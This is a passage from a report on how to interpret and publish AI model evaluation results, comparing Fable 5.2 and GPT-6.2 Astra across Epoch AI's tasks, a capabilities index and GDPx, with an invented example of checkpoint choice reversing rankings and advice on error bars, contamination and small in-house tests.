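Epoch AI may have tested a different checkpoint or different settings from those that customers received. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) reported the model's release on 17 November, the day Epoch AI published its results. Grading by hand takes time, so Epoch AI probably had early access.

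Scores from the two rounds are comparable only if the tasks, rubrics and graders stayed the same. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% in October, and Anthropic's model appears to have gained 17 points in a month while OpenAI's gained none. But Epoch AI has already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Removing tasks that a model has mastered lowers its average, so changes of this kind would tend to hide progress.

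Several explanations could reconcile the tie on the index with the gap on the work tasks:

- **Different strengths.** In October, models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones that required judgement. Fable 5.2 may be better at the second kind, which benchmarks rarely test because the answers are hard to grade. A difference in strengths already existed between the previous models. GPT-6 Astra led on the index as a whole, but Lee gives it 164 for software engineering and Fable 5.1 167. Those two models nevertheless tied on Epoch AI's tasks, so that particular difference does not explain the new gap.
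- **An imprecise index.** If the work tasks behaved like benchmarks on the index, a rise from 65% to 82% would correspond to 4 extra points of capability on a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's, and 11 on one as shallow as WeirdML's. A rough tie could conceal a difference of 4 points, but probably not one of 11. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* requires only four benchmark results for a model to get a score, and some of the results come from developers, who may publish their best ones.
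- **Settings.** Reasoning effort, tools or an early checkpoint may have suited one model better in one of the two evaluations.
- **Graders' preferences.** Epoch AI's rubrics reflect its house style, and another organisation might prefer different charts and reports.
- **Tuning or contamination.** Either could have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's benchmark scores. To explain the gap, it would have to have raised them more than Fable 5.2's.

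The two averages cannot separate these explanations, and they are not evidence that OpenAI trained on benchmark questions.

A third test gives yet another order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields where its creators expect the best models to be most valuable, and calls Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive". GDPx has far more tasks than Epoch AI's October round, but its fields include chip design, biology and cybersecurity, which have little in common with drafting short research articles. If Fable 5.2 has safety filters like Fable 5.1's, they could also have affected its results in biology and cybersecurity, but Epoch AI's tasks would seldom have triggered them.

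Kan and colleagues also found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering. This finding alone would be thin evidence, because 206 tasks across 11 fields is an average of fewer than 19 per field. It is more credible because GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor also trailed Anthropic's model on the software benchmarks in Epoch AI's index.

A fair report might read: "In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's research and design tasks. The two were about level on a broad index of benchmarks, and GPT-6.2 Astra led on GDPx." An organisation that does work like Epoch AI's has a reason to try Fable 5.2 first. None of the three results supports calling either model better in general.

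### When the order reverses

The choice of checkpoint and date can change a verdict as much as the choice of test. In this invented example, developer A releases a preview of its second model in April and the final version on 20 May. Developer B releases its first model in March and a preview of its second in late May. Each month a tester runs the models on 400 new tasks, and on about a sixth of these, exactly one model passes.

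| Checkpoint rule | Date | A | B | Lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest final version | 1 May | 66% | 72% | B by 6 (2 to 10) |
| Newest final version | 1 June | 75% | 71% | A by 4 (0 to 8) |
| Newest version, including previews | 1 May | 73% | 72% | A by 1 (−3 to 5) |
| Newest version, including previews | 1 June | 75% | 80% | B by 5 (1 to 9) |

Changing either the rule or the date reverses the order. Noise probably doesn't explain all of this, since the intervals for two of B's leads exclude zero and the interval for A's lead in the second row almost does. Each row accurately compares a different pair of checkpoints.

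Suppose the tester had committed to comparing the final versions available on 1 June. The report should give that result first and then the alternatives: "On 1 June, A's newest final version led B's by 4 points (95% interval 0 to 8). With previews included, B led by 5. On 1 May, before A's new model came out, B's final version led by 6." Averaging the four rows would give B a lead of 1.5 points, which doesn't correspond to any choice users faced.

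If the tester had not committed to anything in advance, all four rows deserve equal prominence. The conclusion is then that the models' order depends on whether previews count and which developer released last.

### Standards for publishing results

Miller's 2024 paper on error bars is an early guide to what a published evaluation should contain. It recommends reporting standard errors, comparing models question by question, and calculating in advance how many questions a comparison needs.

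Later proposals address problems that error bars don't capture. Xu and colleagues want leaderboards to publish RULER's adjusted scores and ranges of plausible ranks beside the raw ranking. In their audit, 12 of 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier. Angulo and colleagues set out five types of contamination in 2026, which evaluators can use as a checklist. Hugging Face's Community Evals, also from 2026, collects results in one place and marks the reproducible ones. Reproducing a score confirms that the run was real, but doesn't show whether the developer made other runs.

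Some of this is already done in practice. Mercor displays the effort level and an interval beside each score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of Epoch AI's index that has better-justified uncertainty estimates and compares models directly, so readers no longer have to judge a difference from two separate intervals. But basic documentation is still patchy. When Epoch AI examined eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on the other four because they came with too little information.

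### Costs and undisclosed variants

Only some of the reporting these standards require is expensive. Writing down the settings takes minutes, and a tester already has the result for each task before calculating the total. Repeated runs cost more, and fresh tasks and hand grading cost the most. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation takes more work than most standard benchmarks. A tester with little money can publish the parts they can afford and say which are missing. Publishing results by task doesn't require revealing private questions, because results listed by task number are enough to calculate the interval for a difference.

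A buyer can also run a small test. Suppose a company gives two models 40 tasks from its own files and has staff judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The models do equally well on 28 tasks, and one wins 10 of the other 12. If the models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. For a 9 to 3 split, the figure would be about 15%, so the company would need more tasks. People should do the judging if possible, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

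A second objection is that developers will not disclose how many variants they tried, because the number reveals something about how they work and makes their best score look less impressive. Without the number, outsiders can still retest the released model on new tasks or apply Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve to the published lead. Neither method helps much in judging which developer is progressing faster, because that depends on the undisclosed count.

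### When a raw leaderboard is good enough

The raw leaderboard is good enough for many decisions. Somebody choosing a chat assistant can try any two or three of the leading models on Arena and switch if the first disappoints. A leaderboard also works for making a shortlist, provided the list includes models a few points below the leader, because some of them may be just as good.

A 20-point lead on a test of 50 tasks or more is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, since RULER's biggest adjustment to a first-place score was 3.9 points. A lead that large does less to rule out contamination or settings as the cause, as GLM-5.2's fall of more than 21 points on SWE-bench Pro showed.

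The full procedure is worth following when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, as with a long contract, a claim to have set a record, or a government's estimate of how far a rival country is behind. When less is at stake but the choice still matters, the most useful single supplement to a leaderboard is to test both models on a small set of the user's own tasks, which neither developer has seen.
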